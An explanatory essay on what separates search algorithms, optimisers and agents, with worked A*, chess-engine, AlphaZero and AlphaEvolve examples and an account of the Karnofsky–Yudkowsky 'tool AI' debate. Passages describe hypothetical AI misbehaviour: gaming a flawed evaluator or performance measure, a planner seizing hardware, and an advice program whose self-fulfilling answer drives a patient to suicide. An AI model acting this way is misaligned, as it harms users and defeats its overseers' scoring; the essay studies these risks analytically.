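# Search engines, optimisation algorithms and agents: what separates them, and why narrow systems are usually not called agents

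## What do "search engine", "optimiser" and "agent" mean?

A route planner is a program that takes a map, a starting point and a destination and returns the best driving route between them. On a large road network no driver can match it, because it can find the shortest route on the map while people mostly settle for one that is good enough. Chess engines, which play better than any human, and the software that airlines use to assign crews to flights also search through a vast number of options for the best one. Most people think of all these programs as tools, and hardly anyone outside a computer science department calls them agents.

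Computer scientists and philosophers have tried for decades to say what such programs lack, and they disagree about whether the programs lack anything. Some think a chess engine has no goals, while others think it has a goal that concerns only the game and doesn't matter outside it. The disagreement matters to people who study the risks of AI because many of their arguments apply only to systems that pursue goals.

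Part of the difficulty is that "search engine" and "agent" each have several established meanings. "Optimiser" is used even more loosely. Some writers use it for a program that returns the best answer to a stated problem, and others for anything that reliably pushes its surroundings towards a particular state. It is easy to switch between these two meanings without noticing.

### Two kinds of search

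A web search engine, such as Google, indexes an enormous number of pages in advance. When someone types a query, it ranks those pages and shows the ones most likely to answer it. In *Searching for Solutions*, a chapter of their textbook on artificial intelligence, Poole and Mackworth describe a search algorithm as a computation that uses an internal representation of the world to look for a path from the current state to a state that satisfies a goal. They distinguish this from searching the web and from searching in the world, as a robot does when it lifts cushions to find keys.

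In web search, every candidate answer exists before anyone asks the question. A search algorithm looking for a route from Leeds to Bristol has to assemble candidates from individual roads as it goes, because there are far too many routes to store in a list. Poole and Mackworth point out that such an algorithm usually starts with a description that allows it to recognise a solution, but no recipe for producing one. Producing a solution can be much harder than recognising it. In public-key encryption, the set of possible keys and the test for the right one are both clear, but no computer can find that key in a realistic time.

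A chess engine owes its name to the search algorithm at its core and has nothing to do with web pages.

### Scores, spaces, policies and models

Any search algorithm needs a set of candidates, which is its search space, and some way to tell better candidates from worse. The rule that gives each candidate a score is the objective function. Suppose a bakery earns £2 on a loaf and £3 on a cake. A loaf takes two units of flour and one oven slot, a cake takes one unit of flour and three slots, and the bakery has 100 units of flour and 150 slots. With x loaves and y cakes, the problem is:

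- maximise 2x + 3y
- subject to 2x + y ≤ 100 (flour), x + 3y ≤ 150 (oven), and neither x nor y below zero

The search space is every pair of numbers that the flour and the oven allow, and the objective function is 2x + 3y. The best pair is 30 loaves and 40 cakes, for £180. This is a linear program, a problem in which the score and the limits are all weighted sums, and the software that solves it is a linear-program solver.

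Quite different objective functions can apply to the same search space. Poole and Mackworth note that the "best" route may be the shortest, the quickest, or the one that scores best on a combination of fuel, tolls and how pleasant the road is. The combined score is hard to specify because drivers often cannot say how they trade scenery against time. Once someone has specified it, the planner searches as before, with a more complicated score. In the *Introduction* to a textbook on search methods, Khemani describes the same division of labour, in which the user supplies the goals and a description of the domain, and the machine finds a solution by trial and error.

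Often the answer is a sequence of actions rather than a pair of numbers, and each candidate is a path through a series of states. Poole and Mackworth's *State Spaces* defines a state as everything needed to predict what an action will do and to check whether the goal has been reached. For a route planner, a state is a location, perhaps with a direction of travel. The simplest methods assume that the program knows the whole space and can predict the effect of every action with certainty. These assumptions fail when a driver takes a wrong turn or meets a closed road.

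A system's environment is whatever its inputs come from and its outputs can affect, and it need not be physical. A chess engine's environment is the board, the clock and the opponent. In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of the most widely used AI textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, Russell and Norvig argue that an environment's complexity matters more than whether it is "real". A robot that inspects parts on a conveyor belt has a physical environment but only two actions, accept or reject, while a program that trades advertising on the internet has an environment as complicated as the physical world.

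A policy is the rule by which a system maps what it observes to what it does. Russell and Norvig call it the agent function, f: P* → A, where P* is the set of possible observation histories and A is the set of actions. Their standard example is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, whose policy is to suck if the current square is dirty and otherwise move to the other square. Poole and Mackworth (2023), in *Agents and Environments*, describe a program that buys toilet paper for a household. It orders four dozen rolls if fewer than five dozen are in stock and the price is below 90% of its average over the last 20 days. If those conditions aren't met, it orders one dozen if fewer than a dozen remain, and nothing otherwise.

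Neither policy contains an objective function. The vacuum cleaner has a rule about dirt but no score for cleanliness. Russell and Norvig put the score in a performance measure, which the designer uses to judge the results from outside the machine. They claim that the two-square policy is the best possible if each clean square earns a point at every moment and moving carries no penalty. If each move does carry a penalty, the same behaviour scores badly, because the machine keeps shuttling back and forth after both squares are clean. They also warn that a careless measure can reward the wrong thing. A machine scored on the amount of dirt it picks up could do well by dumping the dirt on the floor and cleaning it up again.

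A world model is the part of a system that predicts what would follow from each possible action. In a chess engine it is the rules of the game, which determine the position after any legal move, and in a route planner it is the map. Russell and Norvig call it a "transition model" in a later edition of *Intelligent Agents*, and add that a system can learn which action works best without learning how that action changes its environment. A system that chooses good actions therefore may not have a world model.

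A system is narrow if its inputs, outputs and objective all belong to one kind of problem, and general to the extent that they do not. A chess engine accepts only chess positions, whereas a language model accepts any text. A narrow problem can still be hard and large. Russell and Norvig describe chess as a tiny, well-behaved fragment of the real world, yet a table with the right move for every possible history of play would need at least 10^150 entries, while the observable universe contains fewer than 10^80 atoms.

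### The textbook definition of an agent

Russell and Norvig call anything an "agent" if it "can be viewed as" observing its surroundings with sensors and changing them with actuators. An actuator may be a motor or a robot's arm, but they also count a program as acting when it writes a file or displays something on a screen.

This covers a great deal. A thermostat senses the temperature of a room and switches a heater on or off. Poole and Mackworth, in *Agents Situated in Environments*, count it as an agent that prefers a pleasant temperature, although it "arguably does not know" that it has this preference. Elsewhere they include a worm and a lamp. *Agents*, a set of lecture slides from Simon Fraser University, describes an agent as "something that does stuff" and gives humans, robots, thermostats and Google Maps as examples. So some people who teach AI call a route planner an agent.

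Chess programs are also agents in the textbook sense, but someone who knows only this about a program does not know whether it looks ahead, or whether it represents winning at all. Russell and Norvig describe several agent designs, including simple reflex agents, which respond to their current observation by fixed rules, goal-based agents, which look for actions that lead to a goal, and utility-based agents, which compare outcomes by a score. A chess program could use any of these designs. It could follow rules such as "if the queen is under attack, move it", look for a forced checkmate, or choose the move that leads to the highest-scoring position. It could also learn any of this from experience.

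Russell and Norvig would not regard this as an objection, because they offer the notion of an agent as "a tool for analyzing systems" and say that it does not divide the world into agents and non-agents. They write that one could describe a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display "4" on observing "2 + 2 =", but that this would hardly help anyone to understand calculators. By using the words "can be viewed as" in their definition, they leave the analyst to decide when it is useful to describe a system as an agent.

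The same chapter briefly gives a narrower criterion. Russell and Norvig ask when a taxi driver must treat another vehicle as an agent rather than as an object that obeys the laws of physics, like a leaf in the wind. They answer that the driver must do so when the other vehicle's behaviour is best described as maximising a performance measure that depends on what the driver does. A chess opponent clearly meets this criterion. But the criterion is for one player to apply to another, and it does not settle whether a route planner is an agent.

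### "Is it an agent, or just a program?"

A year after the first edition of that textbook, Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, set out to distinguish agents from other programs, which Russell and Norvig had declined to do. They objected that if the environment is whatever supplies input and receives output, and taking input counts as sensing and producing output as acting, then every program is an agent and the word doesn't help tell programs apart.

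Franklin and Graesser reviewed ten definitions then in use and found little agreement. Pattie Maes of MIT required that an agent achieve a set of goals in a complex, changing environment. Three researchers at Apple required persistence. Another author required action "in the real world", which excludes software. The organisers of a mailing list on software agents had declined to give an authoritative definition. Franklin and Graesser suspected that each definition came from the examples its author had in mind, and they admitted that this was true of their own.

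Franklin and Graesser propose that an autonomous agent is a system that is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time, "in pursuit of its own agenda", in a way that affects what it will sense later. They test this definition on a payroll program, which takes in hours worked and puts out payslips. The program meets the textbook definition of an agent but not theirs, because its output does not normally change what it senses next, and because it runs once and then stops until somebody calls it again. An ordinary spell checker fails for the same reasons, but they say that one that corrected mistakes as a person typed "might well be an agent".

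The spell checker is the most instructive of Franklin and Graesser's examples because both versions do the same task and could use the same dictionary. They differ in whether the program keeps running and whether its actions affect its later input. If Franklin and Graesser are right, making a program's internal workings more sophisticated is never enough to make it an agent. Conversely, a thermostat and a bacterium meet every condition with almost no internal machinery. Franklin and Graesser accept that both are agents, but concede that such a large class is not much use without further requirements.

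Franklin and Graesser's phrase "its own agenda" cannot separate a system that has its own goals from one that merely serves somebody else's, because they allow the agenda to consist of goals that a designer built in. This is why the thermostat meets their definition. In the discussion leading up to the definition, they also say that an agent does not need another entity to supply its input or "interpret and use its output". That condition would exclude many programs whose answers go to a human reader, but the definition itself does not state it explicitly.

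The word "agent" has other meanings outside computer science. Franklin and Graesser distinguish someone who acts from someone who acts for another person with permission, as an estate agent does. Benthall and Clark (2025), in *Validity Is What You Need*, trace the second sense to law and economics, where an agent works for a principal. Philosophers often require more than either sense does and tie agency to intention and mental states, as Cheong, Gao and colleagues (2026) note in *(No) Separation of Concerns*. A route planner could well be an agent in one of these senses but not in another.

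### Seven test cases

Definitions may reflect their authors' favourite examples, so it helps to test each definition on the same seven systems, listed below. These systems differ in ways that matter to the dispute. The linear-program solver does far more computation than the thermostat, but only the thermostat directly changes its surroundings, by controlling a room's heating. The chess engine and the trained game-playing network may produce the same move, but programmers wrote the engine's search procedure by hand, while the network is a large set of numbers that a training process adjusted until it played well.

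| System | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Web search engine | A query, and an index of pages | A ranked list of pages |
| Route planner | A start, a destination and a map with distances or travel times | A route |
| Linear-program solver | A linear objective function and linear limits | The best values for the variables, or a report that there are none |
| Thermostat | The room temperature and a target temperature | A signal that turns the heater on or off |
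| Chess engine | A chess position and a time limit | A legal move |
| Trained game-playing network | A game position | A move, or a score for each possible move |
| Language-model agent | A task in words, and the results of its steps so far | The next step, such as running a program or sending a message, or a final answer |

What each term applies to depends largely on where one draws the boundary round the system. "Chess engine" here means the program that receives a position and returns a move. A website that runs the engine, matches it with opponents and plays thousands of games a day is a larger system that contains the engine. Similarly, a language model that only turns text into text is one component of a language-model agent, which also includes the software that carries out each step and feeds back the result. Franklin and Graesser observe that part of an agent need not be an agent,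 and that whether a system is an agent can depend on its surroundings. By their definition, a robot whose only sensors are cameras is not an agent in the dark.

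## How do narrow search systems beat people?

Narrow search systems beat people largely because they can rule out most candidates without examining them, using methods that depend on the problem. Computers also check candidates much faster than people do, but speed alone would not get a program far in chess. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and machine learning, puts the number of possible chess positions at about 10^47. A program that examined 500 million positions a second, as the fastest engines can, would need more than 10^38 seconds to examine them all, and the universe is less than 10^18 seconds old.

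### Planning a route

A* (pronounced "A-star") is a standard algorithm for finding the shortest path across a map. Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael published it in 1968. It came from a project at the Stanford Research Institute to build Shakey, a mobile robot that could plan its own actions.

For each place n that it has reached, A* computes

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the cost of the best path found so far from the start to n, and h(n) is an estimate of the cost from n to the goal. It then continues from whichever place has the lowest f. On a road map, h can be the straight-line distance to the goal, since no road is shorter than that.

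Suppose a driver wants to get from S to G and can go through either A or B. The road from S to A is 2 miles, and the road from A to G is 6. The road from S to B is 3 miles, and the road from B to G is 3. The estimated distances left to G are h(A) = 5 and h(B) = 3. Expanding a place means looking at the roads that lead out of it.

| Step | Place expanded | Places waiting, with f = g + h |
|---|---|---|
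| 1 | S | B: 3 + 3 = 6; A: 2 + 5 = 7 |
| 2 | B | G: 6 + 0 = 6; A: 2 + 5 = 7 |
| 3 | None: G has the lowest f, so the search stops | A: 2 + 5 = 7 |

A* returns the 6-mile route through B and never expands A, although A is closer to the start. It can safely skip A because the estimate of 5 miles is not too high, so any route through A must be at least 7 miles long. Without estimates, it would have had to expand both A and B to reach the same answer.

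This works only if the estimates never exceed the true distance. If h(B) were 6, f(B) would be 9, and A* would expand A first and return the 8-mile route. The other drawback of A* is that it keeps in memory every place it has reached. Practical route planners generally use faster methods that process the map in advance.

The objective here is a sum of numbers attached to roads. The map contains places, roads and these numbers, but doesn't represent the driver or the reason for the journey. The same algorithm finds paths for video game characters, because it needs only a set of points, the connections between them and a number for each connection.

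A linear-program solver can rule out even more. If the bakery in the earlier example could bake fractions of loaves and cakes, it would have infinitely many mixes to choose from. But if a linear program has a best answer, at least one best answer lies at a corner of the region that the limits allow. The bakery's region has four corners, worth £0, £100, £150 and £180, so the £180 corner is the answer. Large problems have too many corners to list, so the simplex method, a standard algorithm, keeps moving to a better neighbouring corner until there is none. The solver has no information about what x and y stand for.

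### Looking ahead in chess

A chess engine has to allow for an opponent. It builds a game tree, in which each branching point is a position and each branch is a legal move, and scores the positions at the ends of the branches. It then works backwards, choosing the highest-scoring move on its own turns and assuming that the opponent will choose the move that is worst for the engine. This procedure is called minimax.

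Alpha-beta pruning gives the same answer as minimax with much less work. Suppose the engine has examined one move and found that the opponent's best reply leaves the engine with a score of +1. It starts on another move, and the first reply it looks at leaves it with −2. It can drop that move without checking the other replies, because they could only make the move worse and the engine already has a move worth +1. Pruning skips the most positions when the engine looks at good moves first, so engines use a shallow search to sort the moves for a deeper one.

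Even with pruning, an engine can rarely search to the end of the game, so it needs a way to score unfinished positions. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how Stockfish, a free chess engine, did this at the time. It measured features such as material, mobility, pawn structure and king safety, multiplied each by a weight, and added them up. Such a score is unreliable in the middle of an exchange. If a queen has just taken a defended pawn, its side is a pawn ahead, but the opponent can take the queen on the next move. The engine therefore plays out captures and checks before it scores a position.

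Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had a very similar design. Stockfish has since replaced the weighted sum with a small neural network. According to *Chess AI* (Maharaj, Polson and Turk, 2021), the developers trained this network to predict the score that the weighted sum would give after a moderately deep search. Each evaluation took about twice as long but was so much more accurate that the engine played better overall.

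All these engines maximise a score for a chess position, which stands in for the result of the game. An engine can represent where the pieces are, whose turn it is and a few facts about the game's history, such as whether a player may still castle. It cannot represent an opponent's nervousness or a cash prize. People disagree about whether maximising such a score amounts to wanting to win.

### AlphaZero

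Silver and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built AlphaZero to play chess with no handwritten knowledge beyond the rules. A neural network takes a position and returns a probability for each move and a value between −1 (a loss) and +1 (a win) that estimates the result. Monte Carlo tree search uses both to run many simulations. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows a line of moves until it reaches a position that the search has not yet evaluated. The search then adds the network's value for that position to the average for every move along the line.

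At each branching point, the simulation follows the move with the highest

Q + C × P × √N / (1 + n)

where Q is the average value of the simulations that have tried the move, P is the network's probability for it, n is the number of simulations that have tried it, N is the total for all moves, and C sets how much the search explores. Take C as 1, and suppose that the search has run nine simulations. Eight tried a move with P = 0.6 and averaged 0.1, so that move scores 0.1 + 0.6 × 3/9 = 0.3. One tried a move with P = 0.4 and came out at −0.1, so that move scores −0.1 + 0.4 × 3/2 = 0.5. The tenth simulation goes to the move with the worse average, because the search has barely looked at it. When the time is up, AlphaZero plays the move that the most simulations tried.

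The network started with random numbers and learned from games that AlphaZero played against itself. Training reduced the quantity

(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared gap between the network's value v and the actual result z. The second shrinks as the network's move probabilities p get closer to π, the share of simulations that the search gave to each move. The last keeps the network's parameters, θ, small. The network learns to predict a search's output, which gives the next search a better starting point. A trained network can also play without search, by choosing the move with the highest probability.

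In a match of 100 games at one minute a move, AlphaZero beat Stockfish 8 with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined 70 million. AlphaZero had overtaken Stockfish after four hours of training, although Silver and colleagues used 5,000 specialised chips to generate the practice games. The two programs ran on different kinds of hardware, so the match was not a clean comparison of their methods. Maharaj and colleagues point out that engines built on large neural networks run badly on ordinary processors, while engines like Stockfish run badly on graphics chips.

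The same algorithm also beat the leading programs in Go and shogi (Japanese chess), and *Learning to Play* credits AlphaZero with being the first to show that a program can be "general *and* strong". The training method is general, but Silver and colleagues used it to train a separate network for each game, and each network is as narrow as Stockfish. The chess network takes in a stack of 8 × 8 grids that describe the board. It can only output a value and probabilities for 4,672 possible chess moves, so it cannot represent a move in shogi.

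Stockfish again leads other chess engines, partly because its developers now train its network on positions scored by Leela Chess Zero, an open project that set out to reproduce AlphaZero. Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* reports that Stockfish won the final of the Top Chess Engine Championship in early 2026 by 59 points to 41, its twelfth title in a row. The developers say that Stockfish 19, released in September 2026, gains up to 44 Elo points over version 18. A 44-point lead means an expected score of about 56%. However, Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, rates Reckless slightly above Stockfish 18 at Fischer Random chess, in which the pieces start in shuffled positions, though the gap is within the margin of error. These ratings predate the testing of version 19.

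The developers describe Stockfish 18 as stronger than any human even on old or cheap hardware.

### Where deep search still goes wrong

A beginner can still judge some positions better than a top engine. The best known are fortresses, in which the weaker side has a defensive set-up that the stronger side cannot break. The essay *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* gives an example in which White has extra pieces but no way to use them, and Black can draw by moving the king back and forth. Stockfish scored the position as clearly winning for White until its search came within reach of the fifty-move rule, under which a game is drawn if fifty moves pass without a capture or a pawn move.

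A person sees that White's pieces can never break through, and stops calculating. The engine searches millions of lines, finds White well ahead at the end of each, and reports a large advantage. Searching ten moves deeper gives the same result, because no single line shows that White is making no progress.

Such errors also occur in play between the best engines. *Season 27 superfinal games 91-100, season summary* (2025), a hobbyist's record of a championship match between Stockfish and Leela, mentions a drawn ending of queen against rook that Stockfish scored as a win for some time. But fortresses are rare. A commenter on the essay explains that Stockfish's developers test every change by playing many games between versions of the engine, and that better detection of fortresses had not added enough strength to justify the extra complexity. The developers now say that Stockfish 18 evaluates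 fortresses "significantly better" than earlier versions, so the essay's example may be out of date.

Engines can also miss a win because they rule out too much. Alpha-beta pruning doesn't change the result of a search, but Stockfish also cuts short lines that look unpromising. Maharaj and colleagues tested this on a famous puzzle that the grandmaster Jim Plaskett showed to other players at a tournament in 1987. Only Mikhail Tal, a former world champion, solved it. At a nominal depth of 30 moves (counting each player's moves separately), Stockfish 14 did not have the winning move among its top five. It found the move at depth 39, after 18 minutes. The solution involves giving up a knight when already behind, and the engine had searched such moves less deeply.

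Leela did worse on a corrected version of the puzzle. It examined 60 million positions without finding the forced mate, and spent 92.5% of its search on a single tempting capture. But once Maharaj and colleagues played the first move for it, Leela found the mate after 5.5 million positions, while Stockfish needed about 500 million from the same point. A very selective search can save an enormous amount of work, but it wastes nearly all its effort when its first guesses are bad.

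### Ranking web pages

A web search engine collects pages with crawlers, programs that follow links from one page to the next and copy what they find. Its index lists the pages on which each word appears, like the index of a book. If "bakery" appears on pages 2, 5 and 9 and "Leeds" on pages 5, 7 and 9, the engine can narrow a search for "bakery Leeds" to pages 5 and 9. This takes a fraction of a second, even with billions of pages.

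The search engine then scores each remaining page. A simple rule gives a page more credit the more often it uses the query's words, and rare words count for more than common ones. Google's founders added PageRank, which gives a page a higher score if many other pages link to it, particularly if those pages have high scores themselves. Modern search engines combine many such signals, including how users responded to earlier results.

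A web search engine's objective is a score for how well a page fits a query. The basic method does not look ahead to later states, as a game-playing program does when it considers the position after a move, and it does not predict what a reader will do after opening the page. The search engine beats a librarian because it has a far larger index and can consult it almost instantly.

### AlphaEvolve

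Chess engines and route planners choose among moves and roads that somebody has defined precisely. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind (2025) announced in May 2025, searches among computer programs. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a person first supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator, which is a piece of code that scores any candidate program. The system then repeats a loop:

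1. It picks some high-scoring programs from its database and puts them in a prompt.
2. A language model proposes changes to them.
3. The evaluator runs the changed programs and scores them.
4. The best go into the database, ready for the next round.

This is an evolutionary algorithm in which the language model varies the candidates and the evaluator selects among them. Older evolutionary algorithms mostly changed candidates at random, and a random change to a program usually breaks it. A language model was trained on a great deal of code, so it is much more likely to propose a change that works. However, the model does not learn from the problem. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) notes that the method needs no further training, so any progress accumulates in the database.

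One early result was a way to multiply two 4 × 4 grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best general method, based on Volker Strassen's 1969 work, needs 49. *Google's AlphaEvolve uses LLMs and evolutionary code to solve complex math* calls this the first such progress in 56 years. The candidates can also be search algorithms. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), mathematicians mostly used AlphaEvolve to evolve programs that would search for a mathematical object, rather than to produce the object directly. The language model, which needs far more computing power than these programs, then has to run only occasionally, while the programs it has helped to write do most of the searching.

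AlphaEvolve is suited only to certain problems. Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* says that it needs working code to start from and is not suitable for linear programs, because existing algorithms solve them exactly. It also depends entirely on the evaluator, so a program that exploits a mistake in the evaluator will score as well as one that solves the problem.

Unlike a chess engine, AlphaEvolve contains a language model, which can represent almost anything people write about. But the search loop takes only code from the model, and uses that code only to get a score. Google calls the whole system a "coding agent", but *AgentDiscover* (2026) describes it as a method in which the model "only proposes candidates inside a fixed, human-designed search loop", and contrasts it with a system that lets the model run the search.

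### What these systems have in common

In each system, somebody has fixed the options before the search begins: the roads on the map, the legal moves, the pages in the index, or changes to a given program. AlphaEvolve is the least constrained, since it can return a program that nobody had imagined. But it can only return a program, and cannot improve the evaluator or email a mathematician for advice.

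Nearly all of these systems also work out consequences in a model that is exact or that somebody has supplied. Silver and colleagues gave AlphaZero the full rules of each game, and AlphaEvolve finds out how a program performs by running it. The web search engine is the exception, because it scores pages without predicting what follows from showing them. An exact model gives the other systems a huge advantage over people because they can test bad ideas with very little effort, whereas a driver cannot test a thousand routes in a morning. Without such a model, the advantage disappears. Nobody can use alpha-beta to decide whether to change jobs, because there is no list of legal moves and no rule that gives the position after each one.

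Finally, the search stops once it has returned an answer. If a driver misses a turn, the navigation app detects this and runs A* again from the new location. Chess engines are a partial exception because many can "ponder", or keep searching while the opponent is thinking, though they still make no move until their turn. Silver and colleagues switched pondering off for the match between AlphaZero and Stockfish.

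## Is a system still a tool if a person carries out its answer?

A route planner displays a route and leaves the driving to a person. In 2011 and 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that this makes it a tool, and that far more capable software could work the same way. He was criticising the Singularity Institute, a research organisation concerned with the dangers of machines more intelligent than people, which he thought took for granted that such machines would be agents. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher, replied that "just show me the plan" is much harder to turn into a safe program than it sounds.

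### Two steps

In *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), Karnofsky asked why a computer that could predict the results of different actions could not report its predictions rather than act on them. Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who helped create Skype, answered that even calculating the answer might be dangerous, because a powerful program could take over huge amounts of hardware to do it.

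In the emails that followed, Karnofsky explained that he was picturing something like Google Maps. The user enters a goal, gets a set of instructions and a picture of where they lead, and can then add constraints or change the goal. Google Maps doesn't drive the car unless somebody connects it to one, which he called "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". He also wrote out a program for an AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system that can handle any intellectual task) that would work like this. In words, it goes:

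1. Work out from the user's request what would count as a good outcome, and turn that into a scoring rule.
2. Take each possible action in turn, predict its outcome from a fixed set of data, and score the outcome.
3. Keep whichever action has the highest score so far.
4. When no actions are left, report the best one and show what it would lead to.

The last line is a report, and nothing in the program sends a command to anything else. Karnofsky (2012), in the essay excerpted as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, reduces the idea to a contrast between two kinds of program:

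| | Tool | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | Calculate which action would maximise a parameter P, given a data set D | The same |
| Step 2 | Summarise the result for the user, with likely consequences and alternatives | Carry out the action |

If programmers can separate the two steps, they can choose either version of step 2. Karnofsky believed that nearly all software allowed this separation. Watson, the IBM program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, gave its answers aloud on television, but it could just as well have displayed its leading candidates with a score for each. Karnofsky also counted Rybka, a chess engine, as software that people could easily use as a tool.

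Karnofsky concluded that a tool doesn't want anything and has no reason to trick its user. He argued that it works out which action would maximise some quantity, but doesn't take that action. A route planner, for example, can find the fastest route, but nobody's journey is faster until they follow it. Karnofsky accepted that one could fit a utility function to Google Maps, as to any behaviour, but denied that such a function drives it. A reader's comment in *Superintelligence 16 Tool AIs* suggests instead that Google Maps has a goal, but one that concerns only the pixels on the user's screen. The comment is part of an online discussion of Nick Bostrom's argument that tool software can be dangerous too.

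The data set D is fixed because a program that could gather whatever data it needed would already be acting on the world. If more data would improve the answer, Karnofsky's tool reports what to collect and why, and a person decides whether to collect it. He would also let the tool make a few simple data requests that somebody had judged safe in advance.

His contrast sorts some of the seven test cases more neatly than others.

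| System | Does it look for the best option? | Who or what carries out the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Web search engine | Yes, by scoring pages | The user, who opens a page or ignores it |
| Route planner | Yes | The driver |
| Linear-program solver | Yes | Whoever reads the figures, or another program |
| Thermostat | No, it compares two temperatures | The thermostat |
| Chess engine | Yes | A person at a board, or a website that plays the move |
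| Trained game-playing network | It scores moves without looking ahead | The same as for a chess engine |
| Language-model agent | Not necessarily as a separate step | The software around the model |

The thermostat is neither a tool nor an agent in Karnofsky's sense, because it acts without calculating which action is best. The chess engine can be either, depending on who installed it and why. This is consistent with Karnofsky's point that people can choose between the two, but it means that "tool" describes an arrangement between a program and its users. The same copy of Stockfish can be a tool for someone studying an opening and part of an agent on a website where visitors play against it.

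### The planner cannot check every option

In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky's (2012) first technical objection is to the loop in the middle of Karnofsky's program, which goes through every possible action. Google Maps does not do this even for roads. Yudkowsky says that if he were designing Google Maps, he would start with A* and, if that proved too slow, try a faster version called weighted A*.

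Weighted A* multiplies h, the estimated distance left, by a number w greater than 1, so that the search heads more directly for the goal and examines fewer places. Suppose a driver can go through C, which is 4 miles from the start and 4 from the goal, or through D, which is 7 miles from the start and 2 from the goal, and that both estimates are exactly right.

| | Through C | Through D |
|---|---|---|
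| Distance so far, g | 4 | 7 |
| Estimated distance left, h | 4 | 2 |
| f in ordinary A* | 8 | 9 |
| f in weighted A* with w = 2 | 12 | 11 |

Ordinary A* expands C first and returns the 8-mile route. Weighted A* expands D first, reaches the goal at 9 miles and stops, because 9 is less than 12. The two programs have the same map and objective but recommend different routes. Weighted A* guarantees only that its route is at most w times as long as the shortest one.

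This hardly matters on a road map, because the driver loses only a mile and the designer knows in advance how bad the result can be. Yudkowsky is concerned with problems that have no such guarantee, such as "work out how to do X" for any X. For these problems, the program returns whatever good-looking plan its method finds easily, and someone who knows only the scoring rule cannot predict what sort of plan that will be. In a mild example from chess, Stockfish and Leela both searched for a win in Plaskett's puzzle but spent their time on very different moves.

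This objection works against Karnofsky's program as he wrote it, but it does not show that the resulting plan would be harmful. Karnofsky could answer that a person will look at the plan before using it. How much that helps depends on whether the person can understand the plan.

### Better plans may need new research

Karnofsky thought prediction was the only part of his program that had to go beyond what people and computers could already do. He expected scientists to discover how people make predictions and then run the same method on faster hardware with more data. Tallinn told Karnofsky that prediction was the part that worried him, and later called it "a rug" that hid every potential problem. Karnofsky replied that a computer comparing actions must be able to estimate the effects of each without taking it, and that people do this safely all the time.

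Yudkowsky uses the Rubik's Cube to argue that faster human thinking would not be enough. Anyone can check what a sequence of turns does and how long it is, but no one has a perfect way to measure how far one position is from another, which would let a search go straight to the shortest solution. By his account, it took 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that could solve any position in 20 or fewer. Researchers did this by working out the mathematics of the puzzle and then writing software that solves it in a way no person could.

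Yudkowsky infers that a planner that improves on humanity's best solutions must be able to do original computer science and write its own code. A commenter on his reply says that a system that invents ideas and writes new programs to test them seems both more useful and riskier than one that applies a fixed method to a fixed representation of a chessboard. Karnofsky's two-step outline doesn't distinguish between these systems, because both do their work in step 1.

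AlphaEvolve is some evidence against giving this argument too much weight. It can come up with new search algorithms, but it returns only code. So a planner can invent new methods without being free to choose how it uses them. However, a person has to write AlphaEvolve's evaluator, whereas Karnofsky's program was supposed to work out for itself what the user wanted.

### Explaining a plan means choosing what to say

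Yudkowsky thinks there is a serious and easily missed difficulty in the last line of Karnofsky's program, the report. Suppose Deep Blue advises a player to move a pawn and the player asks why. A complete answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations, which nobody could read, so something has to select the part worth showing. If the designers leave the selection to the program and ask it to make the player understand, the program must predict how the player will react to each possible explanation and choose one for its effect. It is then choosing an action by its expected results, even though it only puts words on a screen.

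Viliam Bur, a reader, gave the best-known example in *What exactly is the difference between a "tool" and an "agent"*, an online discussion of Karnofsky's essay. A patient asks a program for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program answers that he will soon die in terrible pain, and that this report is 99.999% reliable. The patient despairs and kills himself, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

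Another participant pointed out that the example is inconsistent, because the program tells the patient that he will not be cured but counts his death as a cure. Bur replied that the builders might have asked only for an answer that was technically correct and cheap, and that this forecast is self-fulfilling. His reply resolves the inconsistency, but only if the program scores each answer by facts that the answer itself can change.

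Participants disagreed about how easily that could happen by accident. One argued that somebody would have to program it deliberately, because an ordinary design computes the most accurate answer without evaluating the effects of giving it, then passes the answer to a separate display routine. Another replied that a sufficiently general predictor might take its own output into account anyway, since that output is also a fact about the world, and the predictor has plenty of data on it. A third mentioned the safeguard of asking for the prediction that would be accurate if a random event caused everyone to discard it unread.

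Karnofsky's reply to Yudkowsky was much the same as the first participant's. In a comment, he proposed that a fixed routine should print the plan and answer questions about it, with no utility function guiding either task. Yudkowsky granted that this was "not unthinkable" but expected it to be hard, because every plan has countless effects and a useful summary has to include the ones that people care about. Suppose a plan frees a lot of computer storage by overwriting everyone's music. A summary would be worthless if it left out the lost music, but it couldn't include every effect because the list would never end.

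Karnofsky pointed out that Google Maps already handles a version of this problem. He would learn nothing from a printout of its calculations, but the map shows him what he needs. The best answer, from a commenter, is that explaining a route is easy because programmers decided long ago that a line on a map would be helpful. A program that solves every kind of problem would have to work out for itself what to display each time, which would require some model of what its users find useful.

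### Is anything hidden in A*?

Someone who builds route planners might find this far-fetched. A programmer can read every line of A*, and the map doesn't represent the driver, so no route can score well because of its effect on the driver's state of mind.

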